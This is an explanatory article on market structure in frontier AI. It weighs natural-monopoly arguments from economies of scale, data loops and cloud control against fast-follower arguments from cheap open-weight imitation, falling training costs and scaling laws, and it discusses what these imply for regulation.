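# Winner-Take-All and Fast-Follower Competition in Frontier AI

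## What is being sold, by whom and at what kind of cost

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at a given date. The best known are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which write software, draft documents, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies spend billions of dollars a year developing such models and sell access to them. Economists, lawyers and investors disagree about whether one company will eventually take the whole market. Much of the disagreement is about costs, which depend on how developers build and run a model.

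### Building a model and running it

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, gets a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can often check the answer in mathematics and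 programming, so developers build task settings, called reinforcement learning environments, where a model can try and fail many thousands of times.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Suppliers usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. AWS's *Grok 4.5* listing gives the model's price in Amazon's cloud marketplace as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A customer who submits a 10,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary therefore pays 2.6 cents. The same job on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost 7.5 cents at the prices Quartz (2026) gave in July.

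Training is a fixed cost, meaning it does not depend on how much the firm sells. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) includes computing power, data, staff and energy in this fixed cost. Inference is a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit, because every request uses chip time and electricity. Tuning a model for a particular client falls in between, since the supplier pays once for each tuned version.

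High fixed costs and low marginal costs produce economies of scale. Suppose two firms each have a model that costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. If one sells 100 trillion tokens, it has to recover $10 of training cost per million tokens, so its average cost is $12 per million. If the other sells ten times as much, its average cost is $3. To break even, the smaller firm would have to charge four times as much as the larger one, for a product that is no better.

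*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, reduces the supplier's decision to a single condition. In slightly simplified notation, the firm trains the model if

(p − c) × U ≥ F

where p is the price per unit of usage, c the marginal cost, F the training cost, and U all the usage the firm expects to sell over the model's life, with later sales discounted. In the example above, a price of $5 leaves a margin of $3, and the firm needs to sell about 333 million units. If a rival drives the price down to $2.50, the firm needs 2 billion, six times as many. U also depends on time. A model that a competitor overtakes after four months has only those four months to sell at a premium. So cheap imitators do their damage through p, and short leads do theirs through both p and U.

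Leading firms pay for training repeatedly, whereas that condition treats it as a one-time cost. They develop the next model while selling the last one, and they also pay for experiments that never become products. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. The fixed cost is probably better thought of as an annual cost of staying at the frontier than as a one-time cost of entry.

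The marginal cost is also not close to zero, as it roughly is for ordinary software. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) stresses that the evidence supports a split between one-off development spending and recurring costs, but not free operation. Vipra and Korinek judged the cost of a single inference to be low, but added that a business may need millions of them a day. They were writing before reasoning models became common. These models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computing power on each request.

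Contracts further blur the line between marginal and fixed costs. A developer that rents its data centres has to book capacity well ahead of demand. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay much of its promised cloud spending however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with limited or no notice. Chip time that looks like a marginal cost while sales are growing would therefore behave like a fixed cost if sales fell.

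How much training costs affect prices is not well established. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that, across 18 observations, a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher inference price. The paper's explanation is that suppliers spread the fixed cost over a larger user base. That may be right, but the sample is tiny and the result is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. Models that cost more to train also tend to be bigger and more expensive to run, which could produce a similar correlation.

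### Closed weights, open weights and coming second

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it keeps them secret, the model is closed, and customers reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. If it publishes them, which it cannot undo, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it.

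The choice strongly affects p. A closed model has one owner, who sets the price or licenses others to sell it. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model without paying for its training, so competition among hosts should push the price towards the cost of running it. Vipra and Korinek describe how developers of open models can still earn money, either by selling the computing power to run the model or by using the free release to draw outside programmers to their other products.

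A barrier to entry is anything that makes it hard for a new firm to enter a market. Economies of scale are one. Vipra and Korinek add scarce inputs, chiefly computing power, data and experienced engineers, and the growing secrecy about how the best models work. They think these barriers are high at the frontier and much lower behind it.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from having been first, separate from any benefit of having the better product now. If customers stay with the pioneer only because its model is still the best, that is not a first-mover advantage. It also matters what the firm was first at. Google researchers devised the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and published it in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial product.

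A fast follower is a firm that matches the leader's earlier capability soon afterwards, usually at lower cost. The delay is the follower's lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag of the best open-weight models at months rather than years. Lags can be short partly because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities quickly, even from closed models.

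### The firms in December 2026

Three American companies are at the front. Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses. According to Kahn, roughly 80% of its revenue comes from business customers paying by usage, and much less comes from individual subscriptions. OpenAI also sells API access, but it leans towards consumers, and its best-known product is ChatGPT. The finance writer Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI put consumers ahead of businesses and is now suffering for it. Google offers Gemini directly and also bundles AI into products that companies already buy, such as its Workspace office software and its cloud service. Pejic stresses how much of the chain Google owns: custom chips, the cloud, the models and the places where people come across them, from search to smartphones.

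SpaceXAI and Meta have the money to compete but less of a following. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. It sells its Grok models through subscriptions, API fees and government contracts, and according to the research firm Sacra it also leases out computing capacity. The trade outlet Forkast put the leasing at more than 95% of revenue in July, with Google and Anthropic as the customers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models openly and made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use in July 2023. Vipra and Korinek read this as the strategy of a company that had not moved first and hoped to lead in open source instead. Pejic judged in December 2026 that both Llama and Grok lack clout in the market.

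The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), publish model weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills in October 2026.

These competitors also do business with one another. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page shows that Google released a SpaceXAI model in August 2026 on its own platform, which also offers Gemini. Google can therefore earn something when a customer chooses Grok over Gemini. SpaceXAI, in turn, collects rent from two firms whose models compete with its own.

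### Three things that "winning" can mean

People who say that a firm is winning in AI may mean that it has the best model, most of the sales, or a lasting profit. In the following invented example, three firms each meet only one of these definitions. Firm A trains the best model in the world for $10 billion and sells $2 billion of access to it. Firm B has an older model built into office software that everyone already uses, and it spends $16 billion to take in $14 billion, which is most of the market. Firm C downloads an open-weight model, adapts it for hospitals, and makes a profit of $60 million a year on contracts that keep renewing.

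Parekh's (2026) late-November newsletter comparison in *AI* put Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score, with Anthropic ahead on revenue. Pejic found a much larger gap in losses, with OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable.

Market share and profit figures can both mislead. A firm's share of users can differ from its share of sales, since most people who use AI every day pay nothing for it. Profit figures can include items unrelated to sales. According to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the difference came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, which has little to do with whether selling Claude is profitable.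 The operating result is more useful here, but it can also mislead. A firm may earn back double what it spent on one model and still report a loss because it is already spending more than that on the next.

### Three expectations

One view is that a single firm will dominate. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. If that firm captured nearly all the sales or profit and kept them, the market would be winner-take-all. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the opposing view that open-weight rivals reproduce each advance so cheaply that models become a commodity and no leader can charge much for being ahead. A third view is that a few firms will keep outspending one another without any of them driving the others out of the market. *When Do AI Gains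 Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives this view some support by placing the AI sector much closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition, but it describes the market as it was and does not predict that it will stay that way.

The three views are more compatible than they seem, because they are partly about different customers. Vipra and Korinek themselves expect intense competition behind the frontier, and allow that a few producers might share the frontier itself. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which closed models stay technically superior and profitable, but only as premium products for the minority of buyers who need them, while open models handle routine coding, drafting and search at a fraction of the price. In that scenario, the value of a frontier lead depends on the size of this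 minority of buyers.

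## The argument that one firm will take the market

Narechania (2022), a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some products built on machine learning may be natural monopolies. He expected this where a product is expensive to develop, takes a great deal of computing to optimise, and has strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product better for the others. He proposed the kind of public regulation that railways, electric grids and telephone networks once faced. He was writing before ChatGPT existed, when general-purpose models were hardly a business, and the paper is about applications in fields such as policing and medicine.

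In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek applied the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised the argument to account for the many rivals that had caught up. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the whole supply chain, from chips to apps, and called for regulation before the market settles.

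### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

Until the end of the 1970s, according to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, a history of the theory, economists called an industry a natural monopoly if it had economies of scale over the whole range of demand. The modern definition compares total costs directly. A cost function C is subadditive if, however one divides the output between two firms,

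C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $2 per unit to serve, and customers want 1 billion units. One firm would spend $5 billion on training and $2 billion on serving, or $7 billion in all. Two firms that split the customers equally would spend $6 billion each, or $12 billion together. The total is the same if one firm serves 900 million units and the other 100 million, since they would spend $6.8 billion and $5.2 billion. The extra $5 billion pays for the second training run. Vipra and Korinek likewise note in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient, because several firms training large models for the same tasks duplicate the cost, but that it would also have a lot of market power.

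One firm can serve the market more cheaply than two, but two could still both break even at $12 per unit. The argument is that price competition would eliminate one of them. Suppose both have trained equally good models and charge $12. The training money is already spent, so either firm gains by cutting its price to $11.90 and taking all the customers. The other then cuts to $11.80, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $2, the cost of serving each unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At $2, neither firm recovers any of the $5 billion it spent on training, so eventually one quits or sells itself to the other.

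The survivor is then protected from new competitors for the same reason. If it raises the price to $10 and keeps its customers, it takes in $10 billion against costs of $7 billion. An outsider that wants a share of that profit would have to spend $5 billion first, and it can expect the price to fall back towards $2 once it enters. The threat of a price war therefore keeps outsiders away, which lets the survivor keep its price high.

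The example makes three strong assumptions: the models are identical, customers switch at once, and the second firm pays as much for training as the first. If the models differ in ways that customers care about, both firms can charge more than $2. Critics mostly dispute the assumption about training costs, since matching a model some months later may cost far less than building the original did.

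The argument also depends on serving costs. In the example they stay at $2 a unit however much a firm sells, so one firm is cheaper than two at any volume. If chips or electricity ran short and each extra unit cost more to serve, two firms could be cheaper than one in a large enough market. Knowledge Problem similarly argues that natural monopoly is more likely in a small market, and the market for AI is growing.

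The argument also depends on which market is meant. Narechania's 2022 article was about applications. RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* covered pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and adapted the general criteria for natural monopoly to the way developers produce them. Vipra and Korinek made their claim only for the most capable models. One of these markets could be a monopoly while the others had plenty of competition.

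### What the leader has besides scale

Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. A model that checks computer code can also plan holidays or give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many industries. Suppose a coding specialist and a medical specialist each spend $5 billion on training. A general developer trains once for $5 billion, pays perhaps $200 million to tune the model for each field, and can undercut them both. Smaller firms often survive by serving a niche, which large economies of scope would make harder. But Vipra and Korinek point out that a hospital or a shoe manufacturer usually owns the data needed for tuning, so model developers may struggle to replace their own customers.

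Leaders also get scarce inputs early. Korinek and Vipra describe how computing power and talent reinforce each other, because researchers want to run the largest experiments and work alongside other strong researchers. A newcomer therefore has to pay a premium to hire from the leaders. This premium has grown more important as developers have become more secretive, because outsiders have to hire people who know the unpublished methods or rediscover those methods themselves. In 2018 Google still released BERT, a language model built on the transformer, as open source. After ChatGPT appeared, Google began holding back research papers until it had turned the work into products, and OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4.

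These authors differ most over the data feedback loop. In Narechania's version, the first product on the market collects data from real customers before any competitor can. The developer uses the data to improve its answers, and better answers bring in more queries, which supply still more recent data. Narechania wrote, in a passage that Narechania and Sitaraman quote, that such models "may gain an insurmountable lead over putative competitors". Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that network effects of this kind were minor next to economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra later called the loop material, but not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. A leader with a billion stored conversations may learn almost nothing from the next million, while a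 follower with two million may learn a lot. How much user data improves models is an empirical question. The winner-take-all argument is weaker without the loop, but doesn't depend on it entirely.

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that does not depend on having customers. A developer with a better in-house model than its competitors can use it to write code and speed up research on the next model. As long as further progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader could move further ahead. In the extreme case of a model that improves itself without human help, the others might never catch up. This is the only mechanism on their list that would by itself widen a technical lead, and in 2024 the evidence for it was thin. They cited Google's announcement that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, which shows that the tools were useful but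 not that Google was gaining an advantage over its competitors.

### Power from chips and clouds

Narechania and Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The lower layers were very concentrated when they wrote. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for graphics processors used in AI, only the Dutch company ASML made the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

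A company that owns a lower layer can use it against competitors higher up. For example, a cloud company that also sells its own model could charge an independent developer so much for computing that the developer can't match the price of the cloud company's model. It could also give its own model the first chips in a shortage, or bundle the model with office software that customers already pay for. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building its own models, could use that position to strangle OpenAI.

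Narechania and Sitaraman argue that open-weight models do not remove this problem, because anyone who runs them at scale still needs chips and a cloud. They point to Amazon, which in 2019 launched a database service based on the open-source product MongoDB and so profited from others' work. They also doubt that open models would keep up with closed ones that a large company builds into all its products.

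This part of the argument is convincing about where power lies, but it does not fit well with the claim that a single model developer will win. Each of the three big cloud companies can keep a model developer in business. The profit might also go to a chip or cloud company that has no leading model. And owning a cloud gives a company a means of hurting its competitors, but also a reason to sell their models, as Google does with Grok.

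### How a price war could end in monopoly

By late 2024 the market looked nothing like a monopoly, and Korinek and Vipra said so. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of everything else, and OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69% of generative AI spending at the end of that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had beaten the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of two models. OpenAI's best model scored 37 points more than Google's. On that scale, a lead of Δ points gives a chance of winning a comparison of

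1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so OpenAI's model would win only about 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra called this close to Bertrand competition. In the example above, it is the stage at which the price has fallen to about $2.

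They still thought monopoly could follow. They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many markets also had a first mover, then a rush of entrants and years of losses. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, most firms left, and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. On this account, firms accept the early losses for a chance at the later profits. A firm that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning a monopoly worth $100 billion could sensibly lose up to $25 billion trying to get it. Vipra and Korinek had already noted in 2023 that Anthropic and Google were giving their chatbots away, which they interpreted as an attempt to win market share before others did.

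Frontier AI and social networks both have economies of scale and customer inertia, but a social network is useless without other members, whereas one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Korinek and Vipra accept this difference. Whether one firm will take the AI market therefore depends largely on costs, particularly on whether the cost of competing grows faster than the market.

Suppose customers pay developers $30 billion a year above the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each firm $5 billion a year. Six firms can break even if price competition doesn't reduce the $30 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training had grown about 3.1-fold a year. If each firm's total costs grew at that rate, they would reach about $48 billion after two years. There would then be room for two firms if the $30 billion had doubled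 each year, to $120 billion, or about ten if it had quadrupled each year, to $480 billion. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether firms' costs or the amount available to cover them will grow faster, which is probably the most important open question in their paper.

Progress also depends on more than spending. In the talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek said that the effective computing power used for training was growing tenfold a year. Spending grows much more slowly, and the difference comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Followers can buy the same chips and may learn the algorithms.

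Korinek and Vipra saw early signs of a shake-out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the model developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the three developers had realised how few competitors the market could support.

Prices are a poor test of this argument, because low prices are consistent with firms still fighting for a monopoly and high prices with one firm having won it. A better test is whether developers at the frontier drop out and the margins of the remaining ones rise. Two years on, all four of the developers that Korinek and Vipra ranked highest in November 2024 are still training large models, though xAI now belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI, the first mover, has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, which is evidence against the idea that being first decides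 the outcome. It is weaker evidence against the cost argument, which never depended on which firm survives. Two years may also be too short a period to judge by, since the platform battles often lasted longer.

### How the claim has softened

The unqualified prediction that one firm will take the whole market goes further than its best-known academic sources. Vipra and Korinek have become more cautious over time. In 2023 they saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly. In the April 2024 version they wrote of a tendency towards concentration, and by November they wrote that economies of scale and scope "may create" such a tendency in the future. The journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), kept that wording. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a short summary for a general audience, describes a risk that the market tips towards "monopoly or oligopoly". Narechania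 and Sitaraman expected one or a few foundation models for each class of application. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, the notes to an interview that Narechania gave in January 2025, lists "natural oligopoly" as an alternative to natural monopoly.

Most of this work also came before the events that critics now cite. Vipra and Korinek's original paper came out a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Narechania and Sitaraman had a draft out in October 2023. Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 revision came after o1, but before DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models that winter and showed how close a cheaper open-weight model could get to the leaders. These releases bear on whether the second firm has to pay the full $5 billion, though they don't refute the arithmetic of duplicated training costs.

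### The case for regulating early

Narechania and Sitaraman think it would be a mistake to wait for a monopoly to appear before regulating. They rely on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote a 1980 book on the control of technology. Governments at first know too little about a new technology to regulate it confidently, and by the time they know enough, the industry has grown rich and can block the rules. Governments that wait may therefore never regulate.

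Korinek and Vipra don't expect ordinary antitrust law to fill the gap. It works case by case, after the harm is done, and a case can take years. American courts have also made several kinds of claim hard to win. A company that accuses a competitor of pricing below cost must show that the competitor could probably recoup its losses later, which is hard to prove during a price war when, by their account, nobody knows who will win. In a 2009 case about internet access, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to sell wholesale access to its competitors and so didn't have to give them workable terms. A model developer squeezed by its cloud provider might run into the same problem.

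Their alternative is a set of rules that apply in advance, many of them borrowed from the regulation of utilities:

- **Separation.** In 1906 Congress stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. A similar rule could bar cloud companies from selling models or applications.
- **Equal access.** Cloud companies and model developers would have to serve all comers on the same published terms, and regulators might set the prices.
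- **Interoperability.** A common programming interface would let customers change models easily, much as phone users can keep their number when they change company. Competitors might also have to train a shared model together while each kept its own data, which would weaken the data feedback loop.
- **Public options and cooperatives.** A government could run its own cloud for researchers and start-ups, or support one owned by universities and nonprofits. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public programme that merely buys time from the big clouds would strengthen them.

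They also want subsidies, such as those for American chip factories, to go to smaller and newer firms where possible.

Some of these measures conflict with the natural-monopoly argument. If one firm can supply the market for $7 per unit and two firms need $12, a subsidised competitor adds $5 billion of cost. Customers might still gain, since an unregulated monopolist could charge $15. The cheapest arrangement would be one firm with its price capped at $7, but a cap is hard to administer when costs change so fast. If the next training run costs $15 billion, a regulator has to decide whether customers should pay for it. Crane (2024), a legal scholar who also expects some form of regulation to replace antitrust, thinks this regulation will move away from costs and prices altogether. He suggests that governments might instead regulate an AI system's objectives, for example by directing it to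 maximise social welfare.

Early rules also have drawbacks. The Supreme Court has warned that forcing firms to share the source of their advantage can discourage them from investing in it. Vipra and Korinek add that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules may protect the leader. They noted that the heads of Google and OpenAI were asking for regulation at the time. Korinek and Vipra favour more research sharing and open-source development as checks on a leader, except where a model would be dangerous if misused.

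Narechania and Sitaraman answer the charge of haste by arguing that the industry's structure is stable even though the technology is not. That seems right for chips and cloud computing, but it is much less convincing for models, where Korinek and Vipra saw a market with one clear leader become crowded within about a year. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company normally has to meet the law's criteria for three years before the strictest duties apply, and Korinek and Vipra doubt that this is fast enough for AI. But a regulator that had moved quickly in 2023 would have written its rules for OpenAI, which was no longer first in revenue three years later.

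## The argument that fast followers keep the market open

The monopoly argument depends on a second firm paying as much for its model as the first one did. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, dispute this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which is mainly a reply to Narechania and Sitaraman. They accept that very few firms can afford to train the world's best model. But they argue that a firm that waits about six months can train one just as good cheaply, so the leader never has long to charge a monopoly price.

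### The Google memo of 2023

Three years earlier, in April 2023, a Google engineer named Luke Sernau circulated a memo that made a rougher version of this case. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", which is investors' term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*). The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it.

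Sernau based his argument on what happened after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked that March. Within weeks, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and got it running on laptops. Many of them used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, which cost about $100 each time. A group of universities made a chatbot, Vicuna, for $300. In one test, people preferred another chatbot, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought Google could not keep secrets while its researchers were leaving for competitors. He wanted Google to publish the weights of its small models and profit from what others built on them, as it had with Android.

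The $100 and $300 covered the tuning of a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense. Vicuna also depended on the leader's product, because its makers used conversations that people had posted from ChatGPT. And customers did pay. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited in the blog essay *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). Goldstein and Salib's version of the argument is more careful, because it is about what followers have to spend on training.

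### Training cost relative to demand

They first argue that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large relative to demand. In the earlier example, training costs $5 billion and serving costs $2 a unit, so a second training run raises the cost of supplying 1 billion units by 71%, from $7 billion to $12 billion. If customers want 10 billion units, one firm spends $25 billion and two together spend $30 billion, so the second run adds only 20%. At 100 billion units, it adds about 2%.

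Two training runs cost more than one at any volume, so the cost function in the example stays subadditive and the market is still technically a natural monopoly. But as volume grows, splitting the market between two firms raises the break-even price by less. At 1 billion units, two equal firms have to charge $12 to break even, against $7 for a single firm. At 10 billion units, they have to charge $3, against $2.50. Few customers who slightly prefer the second firm's model would pay an extra $5 for it, but many might pay an extra 50 cents.

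This step works only if customers have such preferences. Without them, the price war would still end at $2, however large the market was. Goldstein and Salib argue that the products do differ. One person may find Claude's manner less annoying than ChatGPT's, and a company may use one model for code and another for mathematics. They present this as a final thought, but much of their argument depends on it.

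Goldstein and Salib's figures for the real market are about $100 million to train GPT-4, perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models, and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. Training GPT-5 would then cost a fifth as much as a year of running the models, but that covers only the training run itself. A firm at the frontier also pays for experiments, failed attempts and work on the next model, and Anthropic uses more computing for such research than for serving customers. If a competitor has to match all of that spending, its fixed cost is larger than the cost of serving customers. If it can skip most of the research because the leaders have already done it, Goldstein and Salib's ratio is closer to the truth. The ratio also improves only if firms choose to increase their training budgets more slowly than demand grows.

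### The falling cost of catching up

The second step is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it halves every eight months. If the cost of building nineteenth-century railways had fallen in the same way, they argue, a second company could have built a parallel line for very little a few years after the first, and the waste would have been trivial.

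At that rate, a model that costs F₀ to train today costs

F(t) = F₀ × 2^(−t/8)

to match after t months. A $5 billion model would cost about $3 billion to match after six months and $1.8 billion after twelve. It would take 27 months for the cost to fall to a tenth. So falling costs on their own do not make six-month-old capability cheap.

The estimate covers only better training methods, but chips also improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. With both effects, the $5 billion falls to about $2.5 billion after six months and $1.3 billion after twelve, which is still a very large bill for a follower.

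Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which beat GPT-4 after a training run that cost a small fraction as much. They say it came a year after GPT-4, but the gap was 21 months. If costs halved every eight months, $100 million would still only fall to about $16 million in that time, and DeepSeek reported a little over $5 million. If followers match recent models at a tenth of the cost, they are probably saving money in other ways too, such as by learning from the leaders' published methods or from their models' outputs.

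The railway comparison also overlooks that many buyers of AI want the best model available, whereas a shipper in 1875 could make good use of a line built to the standard of 1870. The leader benefits from cheaper methods too, and can spend the same $5 billion on a much better model. Falling costs therefore limit how long a firm can charge a premium for a particular capability, but a firm that stays ahead can keep charging one for its newest model. Goldstein and Salib nearly say this themselves when they write that monopoly prices are possible only for tasks that the newest model can do and no open-weight model can. Nicolas counts a median of eight weeks between releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, about half the time that open models need to catch up. On that count, the leaders have a new model to charge for before open models match the old one.

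A follower that spends $1.8 billion and then publishes the weights cannot recover the money by hosting the model, because everyone else can host it too. It needs another business, a patient investor or a government to fund it. Free models can hold the leader's prices down only as long as someone is willing to pay for their development, which is a weaker guarantee than the essay's word "indefinitely" suggests.

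### Nearly as good for much less

A follower does not have to match the leader exactly, and the third step is about how little it loses by falling short. The usual measure in this research is the loss. During training, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when computing power is the limiting factor and developers use it well, the loss follows a power law,

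L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the computing power used in training. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power has a loss 10^0.05 = 1.12 times as high, or about 12% higher. The same formula makes large improvements extremely expensive, since halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

The second and third steps work together. Suppose the leader spends $5 billion and a follower never spends more than $500 million:

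| Months the follower waits | Cost of matching the leader's model in full | Follower's extra loss if it spends $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 billion | 12% |
| 6 | $3.0 billion | 9% |
| 12 | $1.8 billion | 7% |
| 24 | $0.6 billion | 1% |

The claim about six months is best read to mean that the follower's model is worse than the leader's was, but within about 9% of it on this measure and at a tenth of the price.

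Whether 9% or 12% is small is harder to say than it looks. Even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, so part of the loss can never go away. According to the survey of earlier results in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they ignore this floor, but a fit that includes it gives 0.154 for the part above the floor. Gundlach and colleagues use such a fit:

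L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

With a tenth of the computing power, the part of the loss that training can reduce rises by 43%. The total loss rises by only 3%, from about 1.84 to 1.90, for a model trained with 10^25 operations. So the same tenfold cut raises the loss by 3%, 12% or 43%, depending on the formula and on whether one counts the total or only the part that training can reduce.

### When a small difference in loss matters a lot

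Customers pay for finished work, and work often consists of many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing a 693-step job. The two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but the second could take on jobs ten times as long.

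They also gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432, although both were leading models at the time. The formula probably exaggerates the difference in ordinary work, where a model can often notice a mistake and correct it.

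Gundlach and colleagues used the power law to argue that followers win in the end. They compared a developer whose budget never grows with a leader whose spending rises about 3.6-fold a year, and assumed that both get the same improvements in chips and methods. On their main figures, the difference in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an exponent close to Kaplan's, it widens for about ten years. They warned that the result might not hold for reinforcement learning, where a model is no longer just imitating a fixed body of human text, or in competitive settings where a tiny advantage decides who wins.

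The same group then found that this conclusion depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that stops at 100%. On a measure with no ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. The length of job a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the leader stays ahead for good. The paper gives the example of two software engineers. The one who checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct will care less and less which model she uses, while the one who wants to hand over the longest project he can will always gain from a better model.

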